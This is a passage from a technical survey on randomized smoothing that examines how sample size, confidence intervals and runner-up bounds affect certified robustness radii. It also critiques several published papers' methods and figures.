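No fixed number of copies keeps PREDICT's abstention rate low for every perturbation inside the radius. For the earlier linear classifier with σ = 0.5, an input at distance 1 from the boundary has R = 1. A perturbation of length 0.9 straight toward the boundary lowers the top-class probability to Φ(0.2) ≈ 0.58. With 100 copies, PREDICT needs at least 67 votes for one class, and it abstains in about 96% of runs. With 1,000 copies, it abstains in about 4%. But a perturbation of length 0.99 in the same direction lowers the probability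 to 0.508, and PREDICT then needs about 100,000 copies to bring the abstention rate back to 4%.

Abstaining is still better than taking a plain majority vote. At length 0.9, a majority vote over 100 copies returns the wrong class in about 4% of runs, even though the certificate is true. PREDICT returns the wrong class in fewer than one run in a million. Proposition 1 holds at every input, including one that an attacker has chosen, as long as the noise is drawn afterwards. If a user certifies x and later runs PREDICT once on a perturbed copy inside the radius, each at α = 0.001, the chance that PREDICT returns a label different from the certified one is at most 0.2% by the union bound.

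That limit applies to a single attempt. Very close to the boundary, PREDICT with 100 copies returns the wrong class in about 0.04% of runs. So an attacker who can try 1,000 times, with fresh noise each time, has about a 35% chance of getting at least one wrong label.

If forced abstention is a concern, Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the top class stays ahead of every other class by some margin. They do not work out the formula, but it follows from their proof. If L is the lower bound on p_A from CERTIFY, the top class keeps probability of at least q at every distance up to

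σ(Φ⁻¹(L) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

and its margin over any other class is then at least 2q − 1. Setting q = 1/2 gives back the usual radius. To keep PREDICT's abstention rate below about 1%, q has to be about 0.77 with 100 copies and about 0.53 with 10,000. In the linear example, with p_A known exactly, the radius shrinks from 1 to 0.63 with 100 copies and to 0.96 with 10,000.

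## How do sample size, confidence level and choice of interval change the radius?

Suppose f returns the same class for every possible input. Then p_A is 1, and no perturbation can change g's prediction. CERTIFY still cannot return an infinite radius, because a class with a probability slightly below 1 could also have received all n votes. When the votes are unanimous, the Clopper-Pearson bound is α^(1/n), so the largest radius that CERTIFY can return is

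σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

Cohen and colleagues call α^(1/n) the tightest lower bound they know of for this case, and no valid bound that depends only on the votes can be higher. Suppose a rule returned a higher value L′ after n unanimous votes, and the true probability p lay between α^(1/n) and L′. The rule would then overestimate p whenever all n votes agreed, which happens with probability pⁿ, more than α.

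For α = 0.001, the ceiling rises slowly with n:

| Noisy copies n | Bound after a unanimous vote | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

The gap between the bound and 1 is about ln(1/α)/n, so ten times as many copies make it about ten times smaller. The radius grows slowly, though, because the tail of the normal distribution thins out roughly like e^(−z²/2), and a small increase in z cuts the remaining probability by a factor of ten. The first tenfold increase in the table adds 0.96σ to the radius, and the last adds only 0.54σ.

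Solving for n shows that certifying a radius r takes at least ln α / ln Φ(r/σ) copies, even if every vote agrees. A radius of σ takes 40 copies, 2σ takes 301, 3σ takes 5,114, 4σ takes about 218,000 and 5σ takes 24 million. Cohen and colleagues give roughly 10⁵ for 4σ, which is the right order of magnitude but less than half the formula's value.

### A stricter confidence level costs little

The largest radius that can be certified depends on the failure probability α only through its logarithm. With 100,000 unanimous votes, the radius is 4.01σ at α = 0.05, 3.81σ at α = 0.001 and 3.64σ at α = 10⁻⁶. If 99,000 of the 100,000 votes agree, the radii for the same values of α are 2.31σ, 2.29σ and 2.27σ. Cohen and colleagues varied α for an ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25 and found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to α.

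Squaring α and doubling n leaves α^(1/n) unchanged. For a unanimous vote, lowering the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a million therefore requires exactly twice as many samples to keep the same radius. A Bonferroni correction over a thousand images requires this change in failure probability. At n = 100,000, applying the correction without doubling n reduces the radius by 0.17σ for a unanimous vote and about 0.02σ for a 99% vote. The reduction is larger for small samples. At n = 100, the correction lowers the maximum radius from 1.50σ to 1.13σ.

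### Why certified-accuracy curves end abruptly

Papers on smoothing usually plot the share of test images that CERTIFY labels correctly and certifies at each radius. Cohen and colleagues' curves fall gradually and then drop abruptly to zero, which they attribute to the ceiling on the radius. With their usual 100,000 copies, the curves must end at 0.95 for σ = 0.25, 1.91 for σ = 0.5 and 3.81 for σ = 1. The height of the final drop is the share of images for which all 100,000 votes went to the correct class. One vote for another class lowers the radius from 3.81σ to 3.74σ, and ten lower it to 3.49σ.

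The sample size causes the drop, so the drop does not show where g stops being robust. For many of the images at the end of the curve, g may be robust at much larger distances.

The ceiling also provides a quick check on published numbers. Cohen and colleagues' summary of their ImageNet results lists σ = 0.5 as the best noise level for a radius of 2.0, with a certified accuracy of 19%. At their usual settings, the largest certifiable radius with σ = 0.5 is 1.91, so the 19% presumably comes from σ = 1.

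Doubling σ doubles the largest radius that can be certified, while increasing the number of noisy copies from 100,000 to 10 million raises it by only about a quarter. More noise also lowers accuracy, because f has to classify noisier images. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, accuracy without any attack was 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.

### Inputs with some dissenting votes

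Most inputs receive some votes for other classes. The next table shows the Clopper-Pearson radius, in units of σ and at α = 0.001, when the top class keeps the same share of votes at every sample size.

| Share of votes for ĉ | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 | No sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | abstain | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.23 | 1.26 | 1.28 |
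| 99% | 1.35 | 1.98 | 2.21 | 2.29 | 2.33 |
| 100% | 1.50 | 2.46 | 3.20 | 3.81 | unlimited |

For a class with 990 votes out of 1,000, the lower bound on its probability is 0.976, and sampling error reduces the radius by 15%. In the earlier example of 99,000 votes out of 100,000, the observed frequency was the same, but the reduction was only 1.6%.

According to Voráček, the margin shrinks as 1/√n near one half and as 1/n when there are almost no dissenting votes. Going from 1,000 copies to 100,000 therefore reduces the margin at a 60% share about tenfold, from 0.049 to 0.005, and the margin after a unanimous vote a hundredfold. At a 99% share, where 1,000 copies include only ten dissenting votes, the same increase makes the margin 14 times smaller.

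Extra copies add the most radius to unanimous inputs, even though the margin there is already tiny. For a 90% share, 10,000 copies bring the radius within 0.05σ of its limit, so further sampling adds little. For a unanimous vote, going from 10,000 to 100,000 copies still adds 0.61σ.

Cohen and colleagues projected how their ImageNet curve would change with other values of n by assuming that each class would keep its share of the vote, without running new samples. This is reasonable for inputs with a fair number of dissenting votes, but too optimistic when the vote is unanimous and the projection is to a larger n. For example, a class with probability 0.99999 receives all of 100,000 votes in 37% of runs. If the vote is assumed to stay unanimous at 10 million samples, the projected radius is 4.83σ, although the true probability supports only 4.26σ.

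### Certifying with 100 or 1,000 copies

Using fewer than 100,000 copies saves computation but reduces the certified radius. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024) measured this reduction in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, using Cohen and colleagues' published networks. They certified every twentieth CIFAR-10 test image and every hundredth ImageNet image at α = 0.001, with between 25 and 100,000 copies. The table shows some of their average radii, with the share of the 10,000-copy radius in brackets.

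| Images and noise level | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.12 | 0.121 (51%) | 0.192 (81%) | 0.238 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 0.203 (53%) | 0.319 (83%) | 0.385 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.50 | 0.276 (55%) | 0.430 (86%) | 0.501 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1.00 | 0.284 (55%) | 0.448 (87%) | 0.513 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.25 | 0.208 (44%) | 0.333 (70%) | 0.477 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.50 | 0.326 (44%) | 0.602 (82%) | 0.734 |
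| ImageNet, σ = 1.00 | 0.425 (49%) | 0.663 (76%) | 0.875 |

Seferis and colleagues report that using one or two orders of magnitude fewer samples reduces the radius by about 20%. The table supports this only for one order of magnitude, where the radius falls by 13% to 30%. Going from 10,000 samples to 100 reduces the radius by about half, and by slightly more on ImageNet. Going from 100,000 to 1,000 is more favourable to their claim, but the radius of a unanimous input still falls by 35%, because its ceiling drops from 3.81σ to 2.46σ.

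They also derive a rule for the share of the unlimited-sample radius that n copies retain on average:

1 − 1.64 z/√n,

where z is the normal quantile Φ⁻¹(1 − α/2), about 3.29 for α = 0.001. The derivation has two steps. It approximates the lower bound on p_A by the normal formula p_A − z√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n), and then works out what this margin does to Φ⁻¹(p_A). The resulting relative loss is a coefficient times z/√n, and the coefficient happens to be nearly constant over much of the relevant range. The rule gives 46% for 100 copies, 83% for 1,000, 95% for 10,000 and 98% for 100,000. The noise level cancels out, in rough agreement with the CIFAR-10 rows.

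Computed with the exact Φ⁻¹, the coefficient stays between about 1.3 and 1.7 for p_A from 0.8 to 0.99, but rises to 3.0 at p_A = 0.999 and 6.8 at 0.9999. The rule therefore overestimates the largest radii. Below about 30 copies it gives a negative radius, although Seferis and colleagues measured positive average radii with 25 copies on every dataset. They state the normal approximation only for n of at least 30.

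A similar argument bounds the loss in certified accuracy. The margin is at most z/(2√n), so an image loses its certificate at a given radius only if its p_A exceeds the required probability by no more than that. If p_A is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the loss is at most z/√n, which is 3 percentage points with 10,000 copies, 10 with 1,000 and 33 with 100. Seferis and colleagues measured smaller average losses.

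The saving matters most when a single evaluation of f is slow. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied smoothing to LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers text prompts about an image. They added noise to the image and had a second language model judge each answer as harmful or harmless, so each answer counted as a vote for one of two classes. A certificate then means that the model keeps refusing a harmful request under any small change to the image. With σ = 0.5, 100 noisy copies of the image gave about 60% of the average radius from 1,000 copies and about 50% of that from 10,000. On four graphics cards, 100 copies took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38 seconds. In the abstract, they report "minimal loss" from using two to three orders of magnitude fewer samples, which is hard to reconcile with losing half of the radius.

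### A formula for planning and a bound for certifying

Seferis and colleagues compute their measured radii from Clopper-Pearson bounds. Their pseudocode reuses the same copies to choose the top class, so its failure probability can be almost 2α. They use the normal approximation only for analysis, because the Clopper-Pearson bound has no simple closed form. They suggest using the approximation to predict, from a small sample, how far the radius would grow with a hundred times as many copies. If even the predicted radius is below the required radius, further sampling is pointless. The predicted radius is not certified, and anyone who wants to claim it has to draw the extra copies.

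The normal formula p̂ − z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed frequency, fails too often to serve as a certificate. With p_A = 0.99 and n = 1,000, about ten dissenting votes are expected. If three or fewer turn up, the formula returns a bound above 0.99. This happens in 1% of runs, ten times the failure probability that α = 0.001 allows. Like the default in statsmodels, the formula estimates the spread from the votes themselves, so too few dissenting votes also make the margin too narrow. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also warns that approximate intervals risk overestimation for extreme probabilities and small samples.

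### Why the Clopper-Pearson bound is conservative

The Clopper-Pearson bound is conservative. Because vote counts are whole numbers, the probability that the bound exceeds the true probability is usually below α. Voráček illustrates this with n = 2 and α = 0.05. The top class can receive zero, one or two votes, so the bound can only be 0, 0.025 or 0.224. If the true probability is 0.2, the bound exceeds it only when both votes go to the class, which happens with probability 0.04. The chance of exceeding it falls to 0.01 if the true probability is 0.1, and is zero if the true probability is above 0.224.

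With n copies, there are n + 1 possible counts and therefore n + 1 possible bounds. The failure probability can reach α only when the true probability equals one of these bounds, and it is zero when the true probability is above the highest bound, α^(1/n). At α = 0.001, the highest bound is 0.933 for 100 copies and 0.999931 for 100,000. CERTIFY cannot issue a false certificate for inputs whose true probability is above this bound, so it leaves the allowed failure probability unused and certifies a smaller radius than it might.

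### Using the rest of the failure probability

A random number can fill the gaps between the possible bounds. Draw W uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of the votes, and compute

L = inf { p : P(Bin(n, p) > k) + W · P(Bin(n, p) = k) > α }.

With W = 1, this is the ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound for k votes. With W = 0, it is the bound for k + 1 votes (or 1 if k = n). Other values of W give a bound in between, so the result is never below the ordinary bound. W. L. Stevens proposed intervals of this kind in 1950. *On randomized confidence intervals for the binomial probability* (Kabaila, 2013) describes the method as adding a random fraction to the count, which makes it continuous.

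Voráček brought the method to smoothing under the name "randomized Clopper-Pearson intervals". He calls the interval from L to 1 the "upper" interval, which can be confusing because its lower end, L, is the lower bound that CERTIFY needs.

The randomized bound L exceeds the true probability p with probability exactly α. For a fixed p, the probabilities of all possible counts sum to 1, so they can be laid end to end as segments of a line from 0 to 1, starting with the highest count. The observed count falls in each segment with probability equal to that segment's length, and W determines a random point within the segment, so the point is uniformly distributed on the whole line. Its position is the left-hand side of the inequality that defines L, and L exceeds p when this position is at most α, which happens with probability α.

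Voráček also proves that the randomized bound is optimal. For any value q below the true probability, no other interval with the same confidence level rules out q more often. For smoothing, this means that if p_A is high enough for a radius r, no valid procedure based on n votes is more likely to certify r. Voráček treats the choice between q and the true probability as a hypothesis test and applies the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which also underlies the radius formula.

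The practical gain is small for most inputs. With 99,000 votes out of 100,000, the random draw can increase the radius by at most about 0.0004σ. Voráček compared the two bounds on 500 CIFAR-10 images, using a pretrained 110-layer network with σ = 0.12 and α = 0.001. He reports the largest differences when the top-class probability is close to 1, where they affect the sharp drop at the end of the curve.

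### A unanimous vote with a random draw

When all n votes agree, P(Bin(n, p) > n) is zero and P(Bin(n, p) = n) is pⁿ. The condition in the definition becomes W · pⁿ > α, so the bound is

L = (α/W)^(1/n) if W > α, and L = 1 if W ≤ α.

This is the Clopper-Pearson bound for a failure probability of α/W instead of α. The table shows the result for 100,000 copies and α = 0.001.

| W | Same bound as Clopper-Pearson at a failure probability of | Radius |
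|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 3.81σ |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 3.84σ |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 3.91σ |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 4.07σ |
| 0.001 or less | 1 | infinite |

In half of all runs the gain is at most 0.03σ, or about 0.003 in Euclidean distance at the noise level of Voráček's CIFAR-10 experiment, but a few runs gain much more. The randomized procedure certifies a radius of 4σ for 2.4% of unanimous inputs, while the ordinary one certifies it for none, so the curve tapers off instead of dropping to zero.

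Fixing W at its average of 0.5 avoids the extra draw but does not give a valid bound for a certificate. It produces the "mid-p" interval, which Thulin (2014), in *On split sample and randomized confidence intervals for binomial proportions*, lists as a non-random relative of Stevens's method. After a unanimous vote, this interval's lower bound is (2α)^(1/n), but a class with a probability just below that value receives all n votes in almost 2α of runs.

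### Should a certificate depend on an extra random number?

As the last row of the table shows, the procedure claims in one out of a thousand unanimous runs that no perturbation of any size changes the prediction. That claim is false if g returns different classes for different inputs, as any useful classifier does. The overall guarantee still holds because these runs count among the allowed failures. One could cap the radius at some large value, since lowering a claim never makes it less safe, but the capped certificate would still depend on the draw of W, with no additional evidence behind it.

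The value of W shows which certificates have weak support. If W was 0.01, for example, the certificate is the one an ordinary procedure would issue at 90% confidence. Kabaila objects to randomizing on principle, because W has nothing to do with the unknown probability and many statisticians hold that one should condition on such a quantity once its value is known. Conditioning on W removes the benefit of randomizing and leads back to a bound based on the votes alone. He also cites Cox and Hinkley, who dismissed this kind of randomization as "a mathematical artifice".

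The more common objection is that two people with the same data get different intervals. Thulin calculated that for 8 successes in 10 trials, the random draw can move the lower end of a two-sided interval by 0.111, nearly a quarter of the interval's length. For 160 successes in 200 trials, it can move the lower end by 0.005, or 4.5% of the length. Defenders of random intervals point out that statisticians already accept methods such as the bootstrap, which resamples the data at random. Thulin replies that more computing time can make the randomness of those methods arbitrarily small, but the randomness of a binomial interval with a given n never disappears.

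This objection is weaker for smoothing than for a medical trial. CERTIFY's noise already gives two evaluators different counts for most images, and running more copies reduces the effect of both the noise and W. On a unanimous input, though, W is the only source of disagreement, and its effect shrinks slowly as copies are added. The radii for W = 0.05 and W = 1 differ by 0.27σ with 100 copies and still by 0.14σ with 100,000.

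A practical problem is that W is easy to redraw. Repeating CERTIFY on an ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues almost two minutes, but an evaluator can generate a hundred values of W in an instant and keep the smallest, which can raise the chance of overestimating p_A from 0.1% to nearly 10%. As a safeguard, Kabaila suggests a public website that issues each random number with an identification number and permanently lists who received it and for which project. For smoothing, publishing the random number generator's seed before certification starts might be enough.

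In 1987, the statistician E. L. Korn proposed taking the random number from the data. Given that k of the n votes go to the top class, every possible order of the votes is equally likely. Korn's method ranks these orders by a fixed rule and uses the rank of the observed order in place of W. Two people with the same sequence of votes then get the same interval, although Kabaila notes that the ranking rule is arbitrary and that reordering the votes changes the result. A more basic flaw for smoothing is that a unanimous vote has only one possible order, so the method returns the ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound α^(1/n).

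## Is it worth bounding the runner-up class separately?

A random draw can raise the bound on p_A slightly, but the radius can lose far more through the term for the runner-up probability, p_B. CERTIFY doesn't estimate p_B. It uses p_B ≤ 1 − p_A instead, which requires only one confidence bound, so that bound can use all of α. This substitution doesn't reduce the radius if all the other votes go to one class, but it reduces it a lot if they are scattered across classes. The table shows this for known probabilities.

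| p_A | p_B | Radius with the shortcut | Radius with the true p_B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.33σ | 2.33σ |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 2.33σ | 2.71σ |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 1.28σ | 1.67σ |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.25σ | 0.77σ |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | none | 0.58σ |

In the last row the top class has no majority, so the shortcut proves nothing, although the theorem only needs p_A to exceed p_B. Suppose that 45,000 of 100,000 noisy copies vote for the leading class and 10,000 for the next one. CERTIFY abstains. The alternative is to spend half of α = 0.001 on a lower bound for p_A and the other half on an upper bound for p_B. The Clopper-Pearson bounds are then 0.4448 and 0.1032, and the radius is

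(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(0.4448) − Φ⁻¹(0.1032)) ≈ (σ/2)(−0.139 + 1.264) ≈ 0.56σ.

Halving α reduces the radius very little. A rival can't have more votes than all the dissenting votes together, so its upper bound is never above 1 minus the lower bound for the top class. Two bounds at α/2 therefore never give a smaller radius than the shortcut at α/2. Switching can reduce the radius by at most the difference between the shortcut's radius at α and at α/2. With 100,000 copies, that difference is 0.02σ for a unanimous vote and less if some votes dissent.

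The split doesn't have to be even. In the example, giving 90% of α to p_A and 10% to p_B changes the radius by less than 0.001σ. Voráček also varied the split, on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, and saw no significant effect, although adding the second bound raised the average certified radius from 0.50 to 0.61.

A gain of 22% seems to conflict with Cohen and colleagues' observation that the votes against the top class mostly go to one other class. The noise level probably explains much of the difference. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023) note in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* that the shortcut weakens the certificate most when σ is high. Under heavy noise, f spreads its votes over more classes.

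### The runner-up is unknown

The example treated the class with 10,000 votes as the runner-up, but the true runner-up could be another class that happened to get fewer votes. Picking the runner-up from the first batch of 100 copies and bounding only that class would be unsafe. If the chosen class has a true probability of 0.09 and another has 0.10, the upper bound is near 0.093, and the resulting radius is larger than the theorem allows.

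The cautious option is the Bonferroni correction, which computes a lower bound for the top class and an upper bound for each of the others, all at level α/c for c classes. All c bounds hold with probability at least 1 − α, and the largest upper bound also bounds the runner-up's probability, whichever class it is. With a thousand classes, each bound has a failure probability of one in a million. In the example, the correction lowers the radius by less than 0.01σ with 100,000 copies, and from 0.42σ to 0.36σ with 1,000 copies and the same vote shares.

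Voráček argues that this correction is unnecessary because bounding the second most observed class is enough. That class may not be the true runner-up, but it has at least as many votes, so its upper bound is at least as high.

The argument holds if we pick the top class using separate copies, as in CERTIFY. Call the picked class a, and let b be the most likely of the other classes. We don't know b, but it is fixed before the fresh copies are drawn. The upper bound computed from b's votes falls below p_b with probability at most α/2. The rival with the most votes has at least as many as b, and the Clopper-Pearson bound rises with the count, so the rival's bound, which is the one we use, is at least as high as b's. The probability that either the lower bound for a or the upper bound for b fails is therefore at most α.

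The bounds also protect against a wrong guess for a. If the lower bound for a exceeds the largest upper bound among the other classes, and both bounds hold, then p_a > p_b and a is the top class.

The bias from choosing a class by its votes is dangerous for a lower bound, but for an upper bound it only makes the certificate more cautious.

### Is half of α really enough?

Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*. They write that using α/2 breaks the Bonferroni correction and that Voráček's paper is among those that make this error. They refer to a counterexample with a multinomial distribution (the joint distribution of vote counts over several classes).

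Correcting for all c classes is necessary if all c intervals must be correct at once, but a radius doesn't require that. With ten classes and an error probability of α/2 = 0.05% per interval, the chance that at least one interval is wrong can be as high as about 0.5%, five times α. But if the upper bound for some minor class is too low, the radius is still correct as long as the largest upper bound is at least the true runner-up's probability.

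The written description of the counterexample doesn't settle the matter, because it mentions a program that computes the probability of "an event" with and without the correction but doesn't specify the event. It also compares the correction with using an unadjusted α, which is a different mistake from using α/2. The proof above doesn't assume that the counts are independent, so their dependence can't invalidate it.

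### Merging the unlikely classes

Delattre and colleagues accept the need to correct for many classes and reduce the number of classes instead. Their class partitioning method works as follows:

1. Draw 100 noisy copies and find the classes with the most and second most votes.
2. Merge all other classes into one.
3. While the merged class has more votes than the second class, take out its largest member and treat that as a class of its own.
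4. Draw n fresh copies and count the votes for each group, where a group is a single class or the merged class.
5. Divide α by the number of groups, c*, including the top class. Compute a lower bound for the top class and an upper bound for every other group at level α/c*.
6. Compute the radius from the lower bound and the largest of the upper bounds.

The true runner-up belongs to one of the groups, and a group is at least as likely as any of its members, so the largest upper bound also bounds the runner-up's probability. Step 3 keeps the merged class from becoming the strongest rival, because that would shrink the radius.

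Suppose the first 100 copies of an ImageNet picture give 45 votes for "dog", 25 for "wolf", 20 for "fox" and 10 for other classes. "Fox" and the other classes start out merged, with 30 votes in total. This is more than "wolf" has, so "fox" becomes a separate group. With four groups, each bound uses α/4 instead of α/1000. If 10,000 fresh copies show the same shares, the radius is 0.229σ, compared with 0.212σ under the full correction. Two bounds at α/2 with no merging give 0.231σ.

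Delattre and colleagues report that c* is typically between 3 and 5, but c* can be much larger when the vote is diffuse. If 55 of the first 100 votes go to 55 different classes, step 3 runs until there are 56 groups. A separate bound on p_B can also help most on such inputs.

The experiments compared class partitioning with the shortcut and the full Bonferroni correction on 500 ImageNet images and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with n = 10,000 and α = 0.001. At high noise levels, where f spreads its votes, the full correction certified more images than the shortcut, and class partitioning did about as well as the full correction. At low noise levels the shortcut did better, with class partitioning close behind. The gains were slightly larger on ImageNet, where the full correction divides α by a thousand. Class partitioning needs no extra runs of f.

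In the main text, they credit the full correction with strong results at large perturbations. That can't extend to the end of the ImageNet curve, because with 10,000 copies and σ = 0.5, a unanimous vote certifies a radius of 1.60 with the shortcut, 1.58 when correcting for three groups, and only 1.50 when correcting for a thousand classes.

The experiments don't include the natural competitor to class partitioning, which is to use two bounds at α/2. The arithmetic suggests that this would do slightly better. Most of the improvement over the shortcut comes from estimating p_B at all, and how one divides α contributes much less.

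### Base classifiers that output scores

Lecuyer and colleagues averaged the network's class scores over the noisy copies instead of counting votes, and returned the class with the highest average. This smoothed classifier may return a different label from g. The radius formula still applies, with average scores in place of p_A and p_B, because the worst case is again a classifier whose score is 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other.

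One could keep using the Clopper-Pearson bound by flipping a biased coin for each copy, with the score as the probability of a vote. The number of votes is then binomial, but the coin flips add variance.

Hoeffding's inequality and the empirical Bernstein bound both apply to the scores directly. In the version of the Bernstein bound that Delattre and colleagues use in the 2023 paper, with V for the sample variance, the margin is

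√(2V ln(2/α)/n) + 7 ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1)).

The table compares the two at α = 0.001.

| Noisy copies n | Hoeffding | Bernstein, standard deviation 0.1 | Bernstein, standard deviation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.186 | 0.218 | 0.335 |
| 1,000 | 0.059 | 0.030 | 0.067 |
| 10,000 | 0.0186 | 0.0057 | 0.0174 |
| 100,000 | 0.0059 | 0.0014 | 0.0051 |

With 100 copies, the second term of the Bernstein margin alone is 0.179, so low variance hardly helps. With 100,000 copies and a standard deviation of 0.1, the Bernstein margin is about a quarter of Hoeffding's.

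The 2023 paper also explains which networks have low variance. If a class score changes by at most K times the distance between two inputs, its variance under the noise is at most σ²K² (the Gaussian Poincaré inequality). A smoother network therefore gives tighter bounds for the same number of copies. The certificate uses the measured variance, so computing it doesn't require K.

Half of α is also enough for the upper bound here, if we use the largest upper bound among the rival classes. With the Bernstein bound, the largest may belong to a class whose scores have a lower average than the runner-up's but vary more.

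### Using the whole distribution of scores

The average score leaves out information that could support a larger radius. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives the example of a network whose top score is 0.55 on every noisy copy. If the score is 0.55 everywhere, no perturbation can change the average. But a score of 1 on 55% of the copies and 0 on the rest would give the same average, so a certificate based only on the average must also hold in that case. With 100,000 copies and Hoeffding's inequality, the certified radius is only 0.11σ.

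The paper's method looks at several thresholds s₁ < s₂ < … and estimates, for each, the probability that the score is at least that high. Passing a threshold is a yes-or-no event, like a vote, so the Gaussian argument limits how far its probability can fall when the input moves. If P_j is a lower bound on the probability of passing s_j, the average score at distance r is at least

Σ (s_j − s_{j−1}) Φ(Φ⁻¹(P_j) − r/σ), with s₀ = 0.

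A binary search finds the largest r at which this sum stays above the required value.

The lower bounds come from the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the error of the observed distribution at all thresholds at once. With probability at least 1 − α, no observed share is off by more than √(ln(2/α)/(2n)), or 0.0062 for 100,000 copies and α = 0.001. Because this covers every threshold, the paper can choose its thresholds after seeing the scores. It places them so that equal numbers of scores fall between neighbouring thresholds.

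For the constant score of 0.55, the one-sided version of this margin, 0.0059, raises the radius within which the average stays above one half from 0.11σ to 1.18σ. But the margin is as loose as Hoeffding's. Fixing a single threshold at 0.55 beforehand and using a Clopper-Pearson bound would give a radius of 2.48σ, and voting would give 3.81σ because the class wins on every copy.

Certifying the network's confidence as well as its label still requires scores. On Cohen and colleagues' networks with σ = 0.25, the certified radius correlated very little with the score, and many ImageNet pictures had a large radius but a low score. With 100,000 copies, the threshold method certified considerably more images at a given score than a bound on the average did. Both methods allowed the same margin for sampling error, so the improvement comes from the extra information about the score distribution.

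### One bound on the lead

Another option is to bound the candidate class's average lead instead of bounding the runner-up separately. The lead on each noisy copy is the class's score minus the highest rival score. Its average over the copies is never larger than the gap between the class's average score and any rival's, so a positive lower bound on the average lead proves that the class comes first. This single bound can use all of α, however many classes there are.

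A class's average lead, meaning its score minus the highest other score on each noisy copy, can be negative even when the class has the highest average score, because the strongest rival may change from copy to copy. Suppose one class always scores 0.4, while two others alternate between 0.5 and 0.1, so that one of them always scores 0.5. The first class has the highest average, 0.4 against 0.3, but its lead is −0.1 on every copy. If votes are used instead of scores, the lead is 1 when the class wins and −1 when it loses, so its average is 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the class wins. The certificate is then the same as with the shortcut of bounding the runner-up's probability by 1 − p. In *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, using the lead certified slightly more images than requiring an average score above one half.

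*Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* compares a single bound on the lead with Bonferroni-corrected bounds on every class. It uses bounds derived from betting games, which also stay valid if sampling stops early. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, switching to the single bound raised the share of images certified with a lead of 0.5 from 15.7% to 17.3% with 100 copies, but only from 32.2% to 32.9% with 500. The gain shrank as expected, since the correction matters most in small samples. The paper's statement of the empirical Bernstein bound has ln(1/α) where the 2023 paper has ln(2/α), which doubles the failure probability that the theorem allows.

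### Two larger gains that don't hold up

For votes, the same paper tries to bound the difference Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) directly. The idea is sound because two separate bounds at α/2 guard against both counts being unlucky at once, which has probability below α. In the example with 45,000 and 10,000 votes, the real chance of an excessive radius is about one in 40,000 under a normal approximation. A direct bound at level α could increase the radius by about 0.004σ with 100,000 copies and perhaps 0.1σ with 100.

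The reported gains are much larger. The table for CIFAR-10 lists certified accuracy by this difference, which is twice the radius in units of σ. With Bonferroni-corrected Clopper-Pearson bounds, certified accuracy is 58.2% at a difference of 2.5 and zero from 3.0 onwards, as expected with 100 copies and α = 0.001. The new method certifies 53.8% of images at every difference from 3.0 to 4.5. No valid method can do that with 100 copies, because even a unanimous vote supports a difference of only 3.0. An input whose true difference is just below 4.5 can receive a unanimous vote in 29% of runs, while α allows a false certificate in at most 0.1%.

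The definition of the bound explains the plateau. Clopper-Pearson uses the probability of a result at least as high as the observed one, whereas the new method, as printed, uses only the probability of a strictly higher result. After a unanimous vote no higher result is possible, so the search rules out every smaller difference and returns the observed difference as the lower bound. The 53.8% is then presumably the share of images with a unanimous vote for the correct class. The same error also makes the smaller gains in the table unreliable.

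The version for scores has a different problem. It applies Φ⁻¹ to the scores on each copy and then averages, while the theorem applies Φ⁻¹ to the average score. Suppose there are two classes, and the first scores 0.999 on one side of a flat boundary and 0.3 on the other. At an input on the boundary, its average score is 0.65, so the theorem gives a radius of 0.38σ. Averaging the transformed scores gives 1.28σ, which is too large, because a perturbation of 0.57σ towards the low-scoring side changes the prediction. The paper replaces Φ⁻¹ with a polynomial to keep the values finite, which lowers the result somewhat but does not remove the error if the approximation is close. The largest gain the paper reports for this version, from 25.9% to 34.7% of images with 100 copies, is therefore not a gain in certified accuracy.

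## How can sampling stop early without weakening the guarantee?

In every method so far except the betting bounds, the evaluator sets the number of noisy copies before seeing any votes. According to *RRISE*, certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with 100,000 copies each takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Much of this work is unnecessary. Voráček points out that ten votes may be enough to see that an input is hopeless, which wastes the other 99,990. For another input, even 100,000 copies may be too few, but CERTIFY has by then used up its failure probability and can't draw more copies and test again.

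### Why watching the bound is unsafe

Recomputing the Clopper-Pearson bound after every vote and stopping as soon as it is high enough weakens the guarantee. Each bound is valid on its own, but sampling is more likely to stop when the votes happen to be favorable.

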